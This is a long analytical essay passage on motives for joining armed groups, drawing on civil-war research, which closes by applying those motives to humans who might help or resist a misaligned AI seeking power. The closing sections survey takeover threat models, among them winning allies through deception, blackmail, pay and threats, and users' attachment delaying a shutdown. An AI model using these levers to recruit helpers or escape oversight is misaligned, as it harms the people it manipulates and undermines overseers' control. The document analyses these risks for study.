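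This may be why the CDF could give its members material help and still remain a force of neighbours. Personal ties also help after recruitment, because a militiaman who deserts or robs civilians has to face his family. But a force that takes only people whom somebody knows will find it hard to grow beyond the villages where it started.

CDF units also abused civilians, despite their ties. In a further analysis of the survey, Humphreys and Weinstein found that discipline within a unit seemed to best explain how it treated civilians. In both the RUF and the CDF, the more disciplined units committed significantly fewer abuses. This is consistent with Weinstein's expectation that undisciplined groups abuse civilians. But a faction's wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because units of the same faction differed from one another despite having the same leaders and sources of money. How commanders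 managed their recruits mattered as well as who those recruits were.

### Does recruiting believers help a group win?

Weinstein warned that uncommitted soldiers could lead a young movement to a quick defeat. If he is right, groups that recruit with ideas should do better in the long run than groups that recruit with pay.

For a long time nobody could test this across many wars, because existing datasets recorded what groups believed or how they raised money, but not what they offered recruits. Soules (2023), in *Recruiting Rebels*, introduced the Rebel Appeals and Incentives Dataset, which covers 232 rebel movements active at some point between 1989 and 2011. Each movement has a score from 0 (recruited only with material incentives) to 4 (only with ideological appeals). The scores are based on written accounts of each group's recruitment and involve some judgement. A group keeps the same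 score throughout, so the data cannot show whether a movement began with ideas and later turned to pay.

In a later study, Soules compared these scores with how the conflicts ended. The table shows what the rate of each ending is multiplied by for one step towards ideological recruitment, so 1 means no change. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

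| How the conflict ended | Ratio for each step | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Peace agreement or ceasefire | 1.06 | 0.91–1.24 |
| Rebel victory | 1.31 | 0.81–2.11 |
| Government victory | 0.99 | 0.72–1.37 |
| Fighting faded away | 0.98 | 0.87–1.10 |

None of the ratios differs significantly from 1. A separate test on 106 African rebel groups also found no link between ideological recruitment and either entering negotiations or winning concessions. Soules stresses that failing to find an advantage does not show that there is none. For rebel victory, the estimated ratio of 1.31 would mean that a group recruiting only with ideas wins at nearly three times the rate of a group recruiting only with pay (1.31⁴ ≈ 2.9), but the data are compatible with anything from less than half the rate to about twenty times the rate. Weinstein's prediction about success therefore has no support so far, but this test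 was too imprecise to refute it.

Belief may also help and harm a group in ways that cancel out. Groups that relied more on ideas were better at mobilising people, but they had more trouble getting weapons and were weaker in battle. Their members may be harder to satisfy with a compromise, which would make a peace agreement less likely. The main comparison also held a group's military strength constant. This is reasonable if strength comes from foreign money or geography, but if committed recruits make a group strong, it hides part of the advantage they bring.

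Groups that attracted recruits with both pay and belief were less likely to be defeated outright than groups that used only one, but they were no more likely to win or reach a settlement. One explanation is that pay brings in the fighters and weapons a group needs, while belief keeps enough members from leaving. Another is that only groups already strong enough to survive can offer both.

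## Do people join with the motives they later report?

Most evidence about motives comes from what people said after they joined, often after the war ended. Wood's peasants and the former fighters in Sierra Leone were mostly explaining choices they had made years earlier. Some people have good reason to hide why they joined, and others may misremember.

### What can go wrong with a later account

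Researchers can interview only survivors, and recruits with different motives may not survive at the same rate. Viterna (2006), in *Pulled, Pushed, and Persuaded*, quotes a commander in the FMLN, the Salvadoran rebel alliance, who had 114 people in his zone when he took charge. He had nearly as many when the war ended, but only 17 of the original group had survived. Suppose 100 people join such a force out of conviction early in a war, and 100 join for adventure near the end. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second die, researchers can interview 50 people who joined out of conviction and 90 who joined for adventure. Conviction will seem to have motivated just over a third of recruits, although it motivated half.

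People also protect their reputations. Someone who served an unpopular side may say that he had no choice. Kalyvas warns that this claim can be self-serving, though it is sometimes true. A Kurdish village guard in Turkey, asked what had happened to the homes of men who refused to serve the government, replied, "Oh, they were burned." A veteran whose side won may remember more enthusiasm than he felt. In El Salvador, neither side won outright and the FMLN became a political party, so a woman who joined it might recall doing so gladly if she still votes for it, or recall that commanders forced her if she is disillusioned.

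Some people fear the interviewer or anyone else who might hear the recording. In 2000, Boston College wanted the historian Anthony McIntyre to interview former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). According to History News Network, he first needed a guarantee of confidentiality, because the interviews would cover bombings and murders and the IRA did not forgive informers. Police in Northern Ireland later obtained some of the recordings through the American courts, so talking may be unsafe even when the promise of confidentiality is sincere.

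The hardest distortion to detect is sincere misremembering, which can happen because armed groups teach their members what they are fighting for. The FMLN sent new recruits to political classes taught in simple language, and one commander said they should at least understand the basic reasons for the war. A woman who fled to the guerrillas after a massacre and attended the classes a month later might honestly remember injustice as her reason for joining.

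### Wood's and Kalyvas's answers

In her chapter in the volume edited by Goodwin and colleagues, Wood acknowledges that pride in agency may at first have been "an unintended consequence of participation" and not a reason people began to participate.

She still thinks the interviews are good evidence of earlier motives. Some took place in Tenancingo from 1987, when nobody knew how the war would end. She returned to many of the same people over four or five years, and they stayed eager to talk even though she brought no money for local projects. Journalists and researchers had visited very few of the communities she studied in Usulután. In the FMLN's northern strongholds, which received many more visitors, people's testimony sounded rehearsed to her.

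These are good reasons to believe that people meant what they said. They are weaker evidence of why people first became involved, because even an interview in 1987 came several years after the worst of the killing. An activist might give the same answer every year from 1987 to 1991 and still have joined for a different reason in 1981.

Kalyvas avoids the problem by studying behavior without inferring beliefs from it. He also distinguishes reasons for joining from reasons for staying. Military historians make a similar distinction, introduced by John Lynn, between why soldiers enlist, stay in the army and fight in battle. A fighter asked why he took part may be answering any of these questions.

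Behaviour is also hard to observe in a war, as Kalyvas admits, and it may not reveal a single attitude. An ethnographer in Divis, a Catholic district of Belfast, found many residents who supported the guerrillas in one role and condemned them in another. Kalyvas can leave such attitudes aside because he is mainly trying to explain violence, but researchers who want to know why people joined need to consider them. The best available approach is to compare people's explanations with the events of their lives, and to do the same for people who stayed out.

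### Three ways into the same army

Viterna did this with 82 rural Salvadoran women, whom she and her assistants interviewed in 2001 and 2002. She chose six villages from a United Nations list of the most violently disputed districts, covering all five FMLN factions. Local assistants surveyed households to find people who had lived and worked in a guerrilla camp. Viterna then selected seven former guerrillas at random in each village and seven other women of about the same ages. Only one woman refused to take part. Of the women interviewed, 38 had been guerrillas, 12 had been collaborators with a regular task such as cooking for a camp, and 32 had been neither.

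About 82 percent of both the guerrillas and the other women had a close relative in the FMLN, so family ties alone do not explain why the guerrillas joined. Guerrillas were significantly more likely to have belonged to a political or religious organisation that wanted reform (40 percent, compared with 16 percent of the other women), but most had not.

Viterna found that the guerrillas had followed three different paths:

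| Path | Number of women | Main reason they gave | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicised | 7 | To fight an unjust government | All had belonged to reform organisations; six joined in 1980–1981 |
| Reluctant | 14 | To survive | Most fled attacks on their villages in 1980–1983 |
| Recruited | 17 | Adventure or revenge | All but one came from refugee camps or resettled communities; all but one joined in 1985–1991 |

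The politicised women come closest to the usual picture of a revolutionary. One of them, whom Viterna calls Alicia, was the daughter of a founder of a large peasant federation. She put up her hand at a women's meeting when the organisers asked who wanted to go to the camps, and fourteen girls left together. None of the seven politicised women said the authorities had singled them out for their activism, although earlier research had suggested that state persecution drove peaceful activists underground. Guerrilla recruiters had approached the women's organisations because they expected to find trustworthy sympathisers there.

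However, a woman's past activism does not show why she joined. Fifteen of the 38 guerrillas had belonged to a reform organisation, but only seven of these gave politics as their main reason for joining. Six others said they had joined to survive, and most of them had children, who may have kept them at home until an attack forced them out.

On the reluctant path, the same attack could lead some women to join the guerrillas and others to stay out. Soldiers killed most of the family of a girl called Yenifer, who was about 11, and made her and her mother cook and wash for them for 30 days. The FMLN then offered to take her mother and sister to a refugee camp in Honduras. Her sister went with a five-month-old baby. Yenifer joined the guerrillas because everyone said that Honduran soldiers raped young girls who tried to reach the camps. Viterna looked for evidence of these rapes but could not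 confirm any.

Another girl, Blanca, wanted safety and got as far as the border with her mother. Her FMLN escorts let old people and small children continue but sent her back to fight. Other women told Viterna that the FMLN did this to protect the girls, since Honduran soldiers assumed that any young woman without a child was a guerrilla. The FMLN also needed recruits.

Refugee camps had a similarly mixed effect. They gave many women a way to avoid the fighting, but guerrilla sympathisers ran schools there and recruiters called groups of girls together. The typical recruited guerrilla was 13 when she joined. A girl called Magaly said she had only wanted to see what life with the guerrillas was like. Another, Lupe, wanted to avenge her father and sisters.

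Recruiters were selective about whom they invited. Among 26 women in refugee camps who did not join, recruiters had invited half of those with a missing parent but only a quarter of those whose families were complete. Sixteen of the 26 had received no invitation, so their staying out does not show that they felt less outrage or more fear than the women who joined.

### What the three paths mean for each account

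Viterna's findings limit how much the security account can explain, because only 14 of the 38 guerrillas said they had joined to survive. Most of the recruited women left the relative safety of a refugee camp for a war, at a time when the army was killing less indiscriminately than before. Three women in similar circumstances told Viterna they had stayed in the camps simply because they were afraid, as the security account would predict for all the women in that position. Viterna thinks state violence helped cause most of the recruitment, but often indirectly. Years before the girls joined, it had filled the camps and given recruiters a message about revenge.

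The findings also support Wood's explanation less well among guerrillas than among civilians, the group she mainly studied. Only seven guerrillas gave political reasons. Nine of the 12 collaborators, however, said they had helped because the cause was just, much as Wood would expect. The other three said they had helped to survive. Some families gained things from collaborating that they might have lost by stopping. Marina's family had been living on bananas until the guerrillas brought them corn, rice and beans to cook and let them share the food. Some parents told recruiters that they would keep helping as long as their daughters stayed at home.

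More than seven of the guerrillas probably acted from conviction in the broad sense. Viterna treats revenge as a personal motive, but a girl who wanted to fight the army that had killed her father may have felt both private anger and outrage at an injustice. "Recruited" describes how she joined the guerrillas but does not fully explain why.

Viterna took precautions against faulty memory. She asked about events before reasons, and dated the events by massacres, the paving of a road or the ages of a woman's children. She also checked whether women's current opinions of the FMLN predicted which path they described, and found no significant relationship. But with only 82 women, only a correlation of about 0.2 or higher would have been significant, so she could have missed a modest bias.

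The one significant relationship was that politicised guerrillas were more likely to be community leaders when interviewed. Joining for political reasons may have prepared them to lead, or leading may have encouraged them to remember their youth as political. If the second explanation is right, even seven is too high a count of those who joined for political reasons. But Viterna notes that politicised women may have served longer and in greater danger, so more of them may have died before she could interview them.

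The book *Analytic Induction for Social Research* further checks the women's accounts by turning each path into a profile of life circumstances. The profile for recruited guerrillas describes young, childless women who joined late in the war from a refugee camp or resettled community and had a missing parent or a relative in the FMLN. It fits 15 of the 17 recruited women and 15 percent of the other women. The profile for politicised guerrillas fits five of the seven politicised women and 4 percent of the rest. The women's stories therefore match what happened to them. But the book derives the profiles from the same 82 women, which partly guarantees a good fit, and people may also build their explanations from the main events of their lives.

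Women's paths into the army may not be typical of all recruits. *Women in War* (Viterna 2013) draws on 230 interviews with men and women. According to Sierra Becerra's *Salvadoran Women Combatants*, the book found that politicised recruits were mostly men, because rural women had been less prominent in the protests before the war. Sierra Becerra objects that the book neglects women's political motives. The largest FMLN faction often recruited women who were already active in their communities. Every faction also set up women's organisations, but the book does not examine their aims or debates.

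### How motives change inside a group

Drawing on Stoll's fieldwork in Guatemala, Kalyvas describes men who had joined the army's village patrols for safety. When they were reluctant to kill, an officer ordered them to choose executioners by drawing lots. Later, the whole patrol had to stab a victim tied to a tree. Before long, some of the men were volunteering to kill. In the town of Cotzal, a patrol that residents had not wanted became a source of solidarity among them.

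Shared danger and shared guilt can both produce this change. Men who guard a village together may become loyal to one another even if they dislike the army that armed them. A man who has helped kill a neighbour has little hope that the other side will forgive him. A British envoy to America wrote in 1778 that his government's only friends there were people "absolutely ruined for us". Some of the Guatemalan volunteers may have acted only because they feared looking reluctant, so their behaviour does not prove they had come to believe in what they were doing.

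Training can change what people remember as well as what they want. According to Sierra Becerra's review, the women Viterna interviewed insisted that men and women had done all jobs equally in the FMLN's camps. Yet all ten women who arrived with young children remained in low-prestige work such as cooking, while 21 of the 28 who arrived without children reached higher positions, such as medic or radio operator. Viterna thinks the women had accepted their commanders' explanation that jobs depended on ability. Sierra Becerra suspects they may have had other reasons for defending the FMLN's record. In either case, their loyalty seems to have affected how they described the camps, and it could also have affected how they remembered joining.

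Leaving was also hard. The FMLN moved pregnant women and mothers of young children to refugee camps, but expected other women to stay. Several women told Viterna that some guerrillas had become pregnant on purpose when they were tired of camp life. The difficulty of leaving may help explain why Viterna found no significant relationship between a woman's path into the FMLN and how long she spent in the guerrilla camps. The reluctant guerrillas may have come to believe in the cause, or may have been unable to leave.

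### Asking indirectly

Some survey methods let people reveal an attitude without admitting it to the interviewer. *Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall, 2012) describes three. In one of them, randomised response, a chance event that only the respondent sees, such as the roll of a die, determines whether he answers truthfully or gives a fixed reply. The interviewer cannot tell which he has done, but can still estimate the share of the whole group whose truthful answer is yes.

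A list experiment hides each person's answer in a total. Suppose researchers want to know how many former fighters joined mainly for money. They give half the fighters a list of three harmless statements, such as "I had friends in the unit", and ask only how many are true. The other half see the same list with "I joined mainly for money" added. If the averages are 1.7 and 2.0, about 30 percent joined mainly for money.

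This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 if the same 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly. The method does not protect someone for whom every statement on the longer list is true, because his total reveals this. It also cannot correct a false memory, since a man who wrongly believes that he joined for the cause will not count money in his total.

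An endorsement experiment measures attitudes to an armed group without asking about them. Researchers ask everyone their opinion of a policy, such as prison reform, but tell some people that the group supports it. If those people like the policy less than the others do, they probably dislike the group.

Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used this method in 204 Afghan villages in the heartland of the Taliban insurgency. People harmed by the international forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the international forces. The difference suggests that people judged violence partly by who had committed it, rather than simply turning to the enemy of whoever had hurt them. It may also mean that villagers did not expect foreign troops to protect them from the Taliban, which would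 fit the security account.

These results concern support for the Taliban, which is very different from joining it. To learn why people hold an attitude, researchers using an endorsement experiment must also compare people with different experiences, who may differ in other ways too. Random assignment can solve this problem. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai 2020) reports a randomized test of job training and cash among 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar. Training alone raised their living standards only modestly and had little effect on which side they supported. This is evidence about how one kind of material help affects support, not enlistment.

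Researchers can sometimes check indirect survey methods against a known result. PoliSciData, a website for teaching political statistics, summarises a 2016 study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro in which three indirect methods came closer to an official US election result than direct questions did. However, people in a war zone have more to fear than American voers and may distrust even an indirect question. Researchers also have no official record of motives to check people's answers against.

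### Older records and second interviews

Documents written during a war reduce the risk that people misremember their motives. Kalyvas counts Paul Jankowski's study of Waffen-SS recruits from Marseille as one of the very few studies of motives that use such records. One recruit said he had gambled away his week's pay. His mother threatened to send him to live with his father unless he recovered it, and he enlisted when he could not find the money. A veteran interviewed decades later might well leave this out or give a grander reason.

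But people writing or speaking during a war also have an audience. The Marseille recruit could have chosen a foolish explanation because it sounded less incriminating than a political one. Records made before anyone had a reason to justify the choice are the most useful, but they are rare because people seldom write down why they are about to join a secret organisation.

*I'm Not Too Sure what I Told you the Last Time* (2007) compares two interviews, about a decade apart, with the same members and veterans of the Provisional IRA and its political wing, Provisional Sinn Féin. Their accounts were fairly consistent, especially among people from republican families. People who had joined through a particular person after a key event also gave similar accounts both times. Those who had become involved gradually were the least consistent.

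People can repeat a mistake or a family legend for decades, so a consistent story is not necessarily true. But the differences show whose accounts need most care. A man who joined the week after soldiers shot his friend has a definite moment to remember. Someone who first carried a message, then hid a gun and finally became a fighter may never have decided to join at any one point. The historian Peter Hart noticed that IRA veterans of 1916–1923 could rarely say exactly when or how they had joined, but vividly remembered how it felt to belong.

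## Which motives a misaligned AI could use, and which it would face

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers fear that it could try to take power from people. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper on advanced AI called this risk controversial. Many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others thought humanity might permanently lose control. If an AI did try to take power, it might need human help, and the people who helped would be joining a side in a conflict.

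Nobody has seen a conflict with a misaligned AI, so any lessons drawn from civil wars are inferences. Direct evidence does exist on some smaller questions, such as whether people will do paid work for an AI and how they react when a company withdraws a chatbot they are fond of.

### What writers on AI takeover say about helpers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity even if each were only about as capable as a person, because there could be so many of them. He estimates that the computing power needed to create the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US military.

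These copies would exist only on computers, which people could switch off, but Karnofsky thinks human allies could help the AIs avoid this. The AIs might win allies through manipulation, deception, threats such as blackmail, or genuine promises to treat them better once the AIs were in charge, or by making them rich. Most of these methods appeal to security or material reward. Karnofsky also considers the view that AIs have rights and that their victory might be acceptable, but he treats it as an objection to his argument, not as a reason someone might help them.

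Karnofsky compares the AIs to the rebels in a typical civil war, who avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait for a chance to act together. Threshold models of revolution contain a similar idea, but he cites no research on civil wars, and his comparison is more about the AIs than the people who might help them.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model of war, which explains why two sides fight when a settlement would leave both better off. The paper argues that humans and AIs would be especially likely to misjudge each other's strength and to face commitment problems, in which neither side can credibly promise to keep a deal. The model does not explain why a particular person joins one side.

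Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubts that an AI indifferent to people would leave anyone alive. He argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect when such an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends. If he is right, helpers who expect a reward or protection are mistaken, though they may still help because they expect it.

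People might also help an AI out of conviction. Some may share its aims, while others may care about the AI itself, as a friend or a being with rights, whatever its aims are. If the AI turned out to have lied about its aims, people who shared the declared ones might leave, like the Colombian believers who left when their group departed from its ideas, while people attached to the AI itself might forgive it.

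Humans and AIs might fight on the same side. AIs with different aims could fight one another with people on both sides, or an AI that had escaped its developers could ally itself with a government. People who helped an AI might then think they were serving their country, and the evidence from civil wars would apply fairly directly. But the government could not be sure that the AI would stay loyal after they had won.

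### Working for an AI

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks the agents cannot do themselves. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes how a Hungarian artist used the site to pay someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the advertisement gave no reason for the task.

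So far, people seem to do most of the hiring. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that most advertisements came from humans who run or use agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May 2026, nearly all on RentAHuman:

| Label on the account that posted the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Human | 676 |
| Agent or bot | 72 |
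| Other | 31 |

The 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names, and 404 of the 779 had already been cancelled. Users or the website supply the labels, which cannot show who designed a task or benefited from it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that about a third of 303 earlier advertisements had come through automated channels and that workers could not reliably tell whether an AI had hired them. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, though a profile does not show that its owner has ever done a task.

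In an experiment in San Francisco, the company Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna, based on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a shop to run at a profit. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. SFist (2026) reported that Luna had not told them at their interviews that their only boss would be an AI.

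Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco store, was a lenient boss. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) attributes one worker's dismissal to repeated lateness. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging training. It recommended dismissal only after being reminded of its own rules, and people at Andon Labs made the final decision. A co-founder of the company said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

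These cases show that some people will accept money from an AI, or from someone they think may be one, for legal and mostly harmless work, but not that people would knowingly help an AI do harm. A human company also guaranteed the shop workers' wages, and a misaligned AI acting in secret could not offer that guarantee.

### How loyal would paid helpers be?

Gates's model suggests that wages alone will not make people work hard without supervision. Luna could see that a worker was late but hesitated to act on it. A stricter agent might do better, so this one shop is weak evidence about AI managers in general.

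An employer who cannot watch a worker can ask for proof instead. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37 percent of tasks required photographs and 31 percent required evidence of the worker's identity. At least one of three demands (physical action, proof of location or repeated checks) appeared in 75 percent of the tasks labelled as coming from agents or bots and 55 percent of those labelled human. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis to test. If the difference holds up, agents may be making these demands because they cannot supervise people in person. But the evidence they collect could also help investigators find out what happened.

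Research on rebel groups suggests that an AI's paid helpers would be less committed than helpers who believed in its cause. The paid helpers might leave if the work became dangerous, if somebody offered them more, or if they discovered what the work was for. The authorities could also try to win them over with rewards for information, as the British did in Malaya.

Weak loyalty would be a serious problem for an AI that needed people to run risks for months, just as it is for a guerrilla commander, who needs his men to come back the next day and keep fighting after a defeat. The comparison with rebels would be weaker if the AI needed only brief tasks from people who did not know what the tasks were for. Weak loyalty would then be a much smaller problem, because walking in circles for ten minutes, for example, takes no commitment.

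### Attachment to a chatbot

Some people would have reasons other than money to take an AI's side. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for more than a year. Many users protested under the slogan "Keep4o", and the company brought the model back within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai studied 1,482 posts by 381 accounts from the first protest. Users expressed attachment to the model in about 27 percent of the posts, and in 13 percent they said they depended on it for work or other practical purposes. Some users thought of it as an individual that no other model could replace. One, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user compared the model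 to a friend and described crying all morning after losing it.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. About 40 percent of the posts clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping the model or objecting to the changes:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
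| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of the model's replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11.4% |

A post could count under two reasons. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, so the exact shares depend partly on that model's classifications.

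Attachment does not fit neatly into any of the motives found in civil wars. A user who wants a companion back expects to gain something, though not money or safety. A user who thinks withdrawing the model is like killing someone is acting from conviction. In many posts, it is unclear which of these motives mattered more, and a single user may have had both.

Some users also resented how the company used its power. Lai found that 27.7 percent of posts about losing a choice claimed that users had rights, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. The share was 52 percent among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, but there were only 31 of these. Wood's peasants, too, objected both to what they lacked and to how powerful people treated them. But the peasants risked their lives, whereas these users risked very little by posting.

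*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive may lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which is a safety concern. If a much-loved model turned out to be dangerous, its users might delay its shutdown. Users got a decision reversed by protesting in August 2025. The retirement of February 2026 went ahead when the protest was at its height, so OpenAI could still overrule them.

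Lai and Wu both studied what users posted, not what the model had told them. Their evidence is therefore about people who defended an AI out of attachment, not about how people respond when an AI asks for help. Asking might give an AI more influence, but it might also make users suspicious.

### Believing in an AI's cause

The UK government's paper notes that some people see highly advanced AI systems as humanity's natural successors. Someone who believed this might help an AI take power even at great personal sacrifice, and neither money nor fear would easily change their mind. The paper does not estimate how many people hold this belief or how many would act on it. Someone could also approve of a distant future in which AIs replace people without being willing to help a particular AI harm people alive today.

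Concern for the welfare of AIs could also motivate people to help a misaligned AI. Karnofsky accepts that AIs may deserve rights and would welcome a compromise that respected them, but he expects that AIs able to defeat humanity would run the world by whatever goals they happened to have. People can campaign for better treatment of AIs without wanting them to rule. However, someone who thinks that switching off an AI kills it might obstruct a shutdown that the AI also wanted to prevent.

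Such people could be mistaken about the AI they were helping. Thaler's model of rebel leaders who hide their real aims suggests one way this could happen, since an AI might likewise profess concern for justice or for its own suffering only to win support. Its helpers' sincerity would then not be evidence of its real aims.

Chatbots can influence what people believe. The UK government's paper describes an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model set up to favour one opinion. In a later survey, they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. The models then were much weaker than today's, so the study may understate what current ones can do. But the participants risked nothing by changing their minds. The villagers of Hiep Hoa and the frightened peasants of occupied Italy show that people's opinions may reveal little about what they will do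 in danger.

An AI might not need to persuade many people, however. If only one adult in a million would knowingly help a misaligned AI out of conviction, that would still be 5,000 people among five billion adults. An experiment with 1,500 participants would probably include none of them, and researchers could learn almost nothing about them from the average change of opinion it measured.

### Anger at AI and its makers

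The same emotions could turn people against an AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that someone had thrown a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, and others in the industry blamed the violent language of "doomers", people who warn that AI may destroy humanity. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI.

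The people who made these accusations had a strong interest in discrediting their critics, and posts about a book do not establish why someone attacked a house. A single attack is also very weak evidence of how many people would resist an AI. If the attacker did act out of belief in the danger, seeking safety would be an unlikely motive, because the attack could not have made the attacker noticeably safer. Outrage or a wish to protect other people would seem more likely.

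The attacker targeted a person, and many GPT-4o users also directed their complaints at people. One wrote to Altman, "This feels cruel, Sam." People seem to blame whoever they think is in control. Men in eastern Congo also seemed to care who their attackers were. If people respond to AI the same way, they would be angry at a harmful AI only if they knew it was responsible. Otherwise they might blame its developer, their government or another country.

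Misplaced anger could make resistance less effective, since companies, governments and the public might need to work together against the AI. But it would not necessarily bring the AI supporters, because a person may hate a company and still have no sympathy for an AI that has escaped from it.

Pride could also move people to resist. Wood expects pride in agency to be strongest among people who have long been subordinate, and most people today are not subordinate to AI. But the UK government's paper warns that people may gradually hand over important decisions until they are difficult to take back. People who had lived that way for years might take pride in showing that they could still manage their own affairs. That pride would depend on some visible success, as it did in El Salvador.

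### Could an AI offer safety?

Security would favour a misaligned AI only if people thought it could protect its helpers and would keep its word. A version of the comparison of risks used for civil wars shows how these beliefs combine. Let w be the chance that the AI wins, whatever one helper does, and d the chance that its victory would kill someone who had stayed out. Let t be the chance that the AI would spare a helper whom it would otherwise have killed. L is the value the helper puts on his life, and K the cost to him of being punished if the AI loses. His gain from helping is

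wtdL − (1 − w)K

Suppose that d is 80 percent, L is 1,000 and K is 100, perhaps because he expects a long prison sentence. The table shows his gain from helping:

| Chance that the AI wins | No trust in its promise (t = 0) | Some trust (t = 25%) | Complete trust (t = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −90 | −70 | −10 |
| 50% | −50 | +50 | +350 |
| 90% | −10 | +170 | +710 |

It follows from Soares's view that fear gives people no reason to help an AI that would spare nobody, however likely it is to win. In this example, even complete trust in the AI's promise is not enough reason to help it if it seems likely to lose. But if people think it will almost certainly win, they may help it even when they doubt that it will spare them. Belief that an AI is unstoppable could therefore be dangerous in itself, because people might seek terms with an AI they could still defeat.

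The calculation leaves out that a helper may care about relatives whom the AI has not promised to spare, and that the authorities may catch him even if the AI later wins. It also leaves out a collective action problem for the human side, since people raise the chance of the AI victory they fear if enough of them make the same calculation.

Trust would probably be low, because an AI could not always offer protection as a club good, available only to its helpers. It might warn a helper of a cyberattack, but the helper would breathe the same poisoned air as everyone else. If an AI endangered everybody, joining it would not make people safer, and they would look for protection from governments, one another or other AIs.

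An AI may also have less reason than a rebel army to keep its promises after winning. Rebels who take power still need people to grow food and pay taxes. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses when AI systems could survive without human labour, which would mean maintaining their own power plants, mining raw materials and making their own chips. Until AI systems could do all this, even an AI indifferent to people would have a practical reason to keep some of them alive. Once it no longer needed them, whether it kept a promise of lifelong safety would depend on its own aims.

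An AI could still make the genuine promises Karnofsky describes, perhaps because it values honesty or wants other AIs to see that it rewards its allies. But helpers would struggle to tell such an AI from one that kept its word only while it needed them. Samuel, the Ugandan villager who supported the NRA, could watch how its fighters treated his neighbours. Someone who has received a hundred small payments from an AI on time has some evidence about the next payment, but very little about what the AI would do if it no longer needed anybody.

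Threats depend less on trust than promises do. An AI that could expose a person's secrets or shut down a town's electricity could punish people who refused to help, without promising them anything for the distant future. Kalyvas's work suggests that such threats would work best where the AI could reliably carry them out and the authorities could not protect people. But people who obeyed under threat would resent it, and might change sides when they got the chance.

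### Who would help first?

A rebel group needs founders with conviction or ambition before it can protect anyone. A misaligned AI would do the organising itself instead of relying on human founders, so its first human helpers could be people with no interest in its cause.

The evidence so far suggests that pay is a more likely early motive than fear. People already accept small payments for tasks whose purpose they don't know, while an AI that controlled nothing could neither threaten nor protect many people. Some early helpers might also act out of attachment or belief. Rebels usually have to win sympathy after they begin to organise, but some users were already deeply attached to a chatbot when there was no conflict.

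Fear would become a more important motive if an AI gained control of something people could not do without. Kalyvas argues that in civil wars, collaboration follows control. If the same were true with an AI, many of the people who started helping it late would dislike it but expect it to stay in power. They would be likely to desert if it began to lose, so the AI could appear to have overwhelming support shortly before losing most of it.

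The order of motives can differ from person to person. Someone may begin with paid work and continue out of fear. Like the Nicaraguan peasant who fed the contras, he may find it hard to return to neutrality. Someone who discovers that he has helped an AI commit a serious crime might keep silent or go on helping because he expects the police to treat him as a willing accomplice.

### Resisting without hope of winning

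Wood's account of defiance suggests that some people would keep resisting an AI even after their own defeat seemed certain, because expecting to win would not be their only reason to resist.

The invented numbers used to illustrate Wood's model show what a loss of hope might do. The typical peasant joined once n, the percentage taking part, reached 40. If nobody expects to succeed, his pride disappears. Only the value he puts on defiance, 2, is left to set against the cost, and he joins only if

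2 ≥ 6 − 0.05n

which requires 80 percent to take part. The people who valued defiance at 7 still join, even alone. Losing hope could therefore reduce a mass movement to its most outraged members without ending it.

El Salvador is an imperfect guide because the war there was a stalemate, so its peasants did not face certain defeat. Wood's argument also explains why people defy a stronger enemy, but not whether their defiance achieves anything. A few determined people might matter greatly if an AI depended on their work, but hardly at all if it could replace them.

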